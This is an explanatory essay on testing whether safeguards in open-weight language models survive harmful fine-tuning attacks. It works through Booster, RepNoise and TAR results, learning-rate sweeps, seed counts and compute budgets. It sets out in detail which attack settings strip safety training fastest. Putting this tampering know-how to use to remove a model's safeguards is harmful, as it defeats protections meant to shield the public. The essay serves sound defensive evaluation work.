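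Even a very large multiplier gives only limited protection against a skilled attacker. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands such a defense can restore fast training with an overhead that grows in proportion to the size of the model. On a small model with 360 million parameters, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 made the model about four times as large, and undoing one of ten million made it about ten times as large. In the second case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Undoing a multiplier a hundred times larger therefore took only about 2.5 times as many parameters.

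The proof covers defenses that slow training by increasing curvature through the weights. Rosati and colleagues extend their conclusion to any method that works by maximizing training time, but this broader claim depends on several assumptions about the network. The conclusion should not apply to data filtering, where the attacker has to supply information the model lacks.

Booster doesn't fit the proof neatly either, since it appears to make the harmful loss flatter. Rosati and colleagues expect simple flattening to fail because a flat surface allows higher learning rates. They did not test Booster, and Booster's optimizer, AdamW, behaves differently from plain gradient descent. Still, their argument is a reason to vary the learning rate first when testing Booster.

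They also distinguish safety, which means protecting against people who remove safeguards by accident, from security, which means withstanding a deliberate attacker. Slowing an attack can provide safety, but they conclude that even a defense that takes a large training budget to break deters only attackers with little skill or money.

### What the test has to include

A durability claim can be written as a statement about the worst attack within a budget B:

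H(B) = the highest harmfulness of any attack that costs at most B and leaves the model usable

No experiment can measure H(B) directly. Testing attacks gives only a lower bound, because an attack nobody tried might do better. Experimenters can at best rule out the ways earlier tests missed stronger attacks, which leads to seven requirements.

The attack has to saturate the undefended model, or a delay may look like prevention. The defended model needs its own saturation check.

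A simple way to check for saturation is to double the training. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recommended this kind of check in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses against inputs altered to fool a model. If doubling the number of attack steps makes the attack noticeably stronger, the original attack was too short. With 1,000 test prompts and a harmful score between 30% and 50%, a change of less than about four points could be chance. But a small change is only weak evidence of saturation. A model whose harmful score rises four points with every doubling would pass each check and still be 28 points worse after seven doublings, when the attack is 128 times as long.

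A model can also pass because it has not yet started to learn, as happened with Lisa in the shorter Antidote runs. The doubling check should begin only after the model has learned the harmless task or, if the data is purely harmful, after its loss on that data has clearly fallen.

Experimenters need to sweep the learning rate because each defense can change which rates work. They should raise it until the model no longer writes properly and lower it until the attack has no effect. The table illustrates this with results from Rosati and colleagues, giving the average number of steps before a model passed 60% on the biosecurity questions.

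| Learning rate | Undefended | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 93 | not within 510 | not within 510 |
| 5e-6 | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 8e-6 | 20 | 30 | 76 |
| 1e-5 | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 3e-5 | 10 | 33 | 66 |

RepNoise and TAR would both look durable if tested only at a learning rate of 1e-6. At 5e-6, RepNoise lasts only ten steps longer than the undefended model. These results probably overstate the defenses' durability, because the undefended model starts at 48.2% and needs a smaller increase than RepNoise, which starts at 32.5%, or TAR, which starts at 29.0%.

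The sweep should cover both LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning, each over its own range of learning rates, because a defense can withstand one and fail against the other. Experimenters should also report the rank, α and layers of the LoRA adapters.

Several random seeds are necessary because an attacker can repeat a failed run. If a safeguard survives n runs with different seeds, the highest chance of success per run that still fits this result at 95% confidence is

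q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a defense survives an attack on three random seeds out of three, that rules out, at 95% confidence, only a success rate above 63% for the attack. Five survivals out of five lower the limit to 45%, and getting it below 20% takes 14 out of 14. Running this many seeds for every attack setting would be wasteful, so experimenters can first find the strongest settings and then repeat only those.

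The results should include curves of harm and capability over training for both the defended and the undefended model. These curves show whether harm was still rising when training ended and whether a low harm score came from a model that had lost capability. If the learning rate declines during training, the points on the curves should come from separate runs of different lengths, not from checkpoints of one run.

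Finally, the claim has to state the budget at which testing stopped, including the numbers of steps, harmful examples, harmless examples and configurations tried, as well as the GPU-hours. GPU-hours matter because, as with SpecDef, an attacker may be able to take fewer steps by using more compute per step. Developers often leave such details out. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. O'Brien and colleagues note that the report on those tests omits the number of examples, the batch size and the number of steps.

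A claim that meets all seven requirements still covers only attacks that involve training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning remain brittle against methods that need no training.

### Booster as a worked example

Booster's published results on film reviews meet some of these requirements:

| Requirement | Published tests of Booster on film reviews |
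|---|---|
| Saturated attack | The undefended model levels off between 2,000 and 2,500 examples, but Booster does not |
| Doubling check | From 1,000 to 2,000 examples, Booster's score rises from 8.3% to 33.6% |
| Learning-rate sweep | 1e-5 only |
| LoRA and full-parameter attacks | LoRA only |
| Several seeds | No repeated runs reported |
| Harm and capability curves | Both measured at five dataset sizes |
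| Stated stopping budget | 2,500 examples and 5,000 steps |

The doubling check fails by 25 points, far more than chance could explain.

In this setup, with 10% harmful data and LoRA at a learning rate of 1e-5, Booster greatly reduces the harmful score for up to 1,000 examples. A provider that enforces those limits would benefit from using it. The results don't support the same claim for 2,500 examples, where Booster's harmful score is 50.9%, or for released weights, which Huang and colleagues did not design their tests to cover.

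One more run, with 5,000 examples, would have been especially informative. Booster should reach about 75% if it only delays the attack by a factor of two, and level off well below that if it prevents some of the harm. The run would take 10,000 steps, or about half an hour at the speed Huang and colleagues reported.

A learning-rate sweep should come next, because other groups have found that Booster's protection weakens at higher rates. Repeating the 1,000-example attack at 3e-5, 1e-4, 3e-4 and 1e-3 on both models takes eight runs, or about 50 minutes of training. These two experiments would reveal more about Booster's durability than another harmless task at the same learning rate.

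### Whether academic groups can afford this

Few university groups could afford a sweep as large as the 6,720 attacks in TAMPERBENCH. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that testing every possible attack would take far too much compute. They add that nobody yet knows which configurations a test needs and which are redundant.

Meeting the seven requirements takes far fewer runs than that. For Booster, a reasonable plan would be to attack the defended and undefended models with LoRA and full-parameter training at five learning rates, using 5,000 or 10,000 examples, for a total of 40 runs. At Booster's speed, a run takes half an hour with 5,000 examples and an hour with 10,000, so the 40 runs take 30 GPU-hours. Repeating the strongest attack with 13 more seeds on each model adds 26 GPU-hours if each run uses 10,000 examples. The whole plan comes to 56 GPU-hours, or about $170 at the hypothetical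 price of $3 an hour.

This estimate is somewhat low because full-parameter runs take more memory and probably more time than LoRA runs, and the experimenters also have to generate and score the answers. But most groups that can align a model with seven billion parameters could afford even three times the cost.

The Booster paper already reports experiments on this scale. Its tables cover well over 100 fine-tuning runs, which vary the task, the base model, the data and the defense's own settings, but not the attacker's learning rate. Varying the defense also takes more compute than varying the attack, because each new version of Booster needs 1.86 hours of alignment before anyone can attack it, while an attack sweep can reuse the same aligned model. The paper tests about 20 versions, which comes to roughly 37 hours of alignment.

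Experimenters can save more compute by running the attacks most likely to succeed first. One reliable success within the budget is enough to refute a durability claim, so only defenses that survive the early attacks need the full set. A group without the compute for the full set can still publish a smaller test, as long as it claims durability only against the attacks and budgets it tested.

The objection has more force for larger models. Full-parameter attacks on a model with 70 billion parameters need hardware that many groups lack, and running 14 seeds would be expensive. The developer who wants to release such a model is in a better position to pay for the test, and the cost would still be tiny compared with the cost of training the model.

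### When delay is worth having

It is also possible to object that these requirements ask too much, because a defense that only delays an attack can still be useful. This is true, but the value of a delay depends on how much cost it adds. If B(h) is the lowest cost at which any attack reaches harmfulness h, the delay factor is

K(h) = B(h) for the defended model / B(h) for the undefended model

Both step counts have to be the lowest over all settings, because an attacker will avoid a learning rate at which the defense works well. In the results from Rosati and colleagues, the fastest attack took 10 steps on the undefended model, 30 on RepNoise and 66 on TAR. The delay factors are therefore about 3 and 7, though the undefended model's head start probably inflates them again.

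At the one learning rate that Huang and colleagues tested, Booster about doubles the training time needed to reach a harmful score of 33.7%, from six minutes for the undefended model to about twelve. This delay can help a provider that stops every job after six minutes, but someone who has downloaded the weights only has to train for another six minutes.

Delay is also useful against accidental damage to released weights. A developer who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work will stop once it has learned the task. The safeguard only has to last that long, so the right budget is the longest run such a developer would plausibly need, on the kind of data they would use. A defense can help against accidental damage and still fail against a deliberate attacker, as CRL did in the TAMPERBENCH results.

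For released weights, delaying deliberate attackers protects less than the extra cost suggests, because only one of them has to pay it. Casper and colleagues point out that people can copy open-weight models quickly and that nobody can recall the copies. Once someone has removed the safeguards and shared the result, everyone else can download it without doing any training. On a hosted service, by contrast, each customer who wants a harmful model has to attack it separately, and the provider can withdraw a harmful model. A defense that raises the price of an attack from $3 to $300 might discourage most individuals, but for released weights it also has to discourage the most determined person willing to publish the modified model. The budget in a durability claim for released weights should therefore be what that person could spend.
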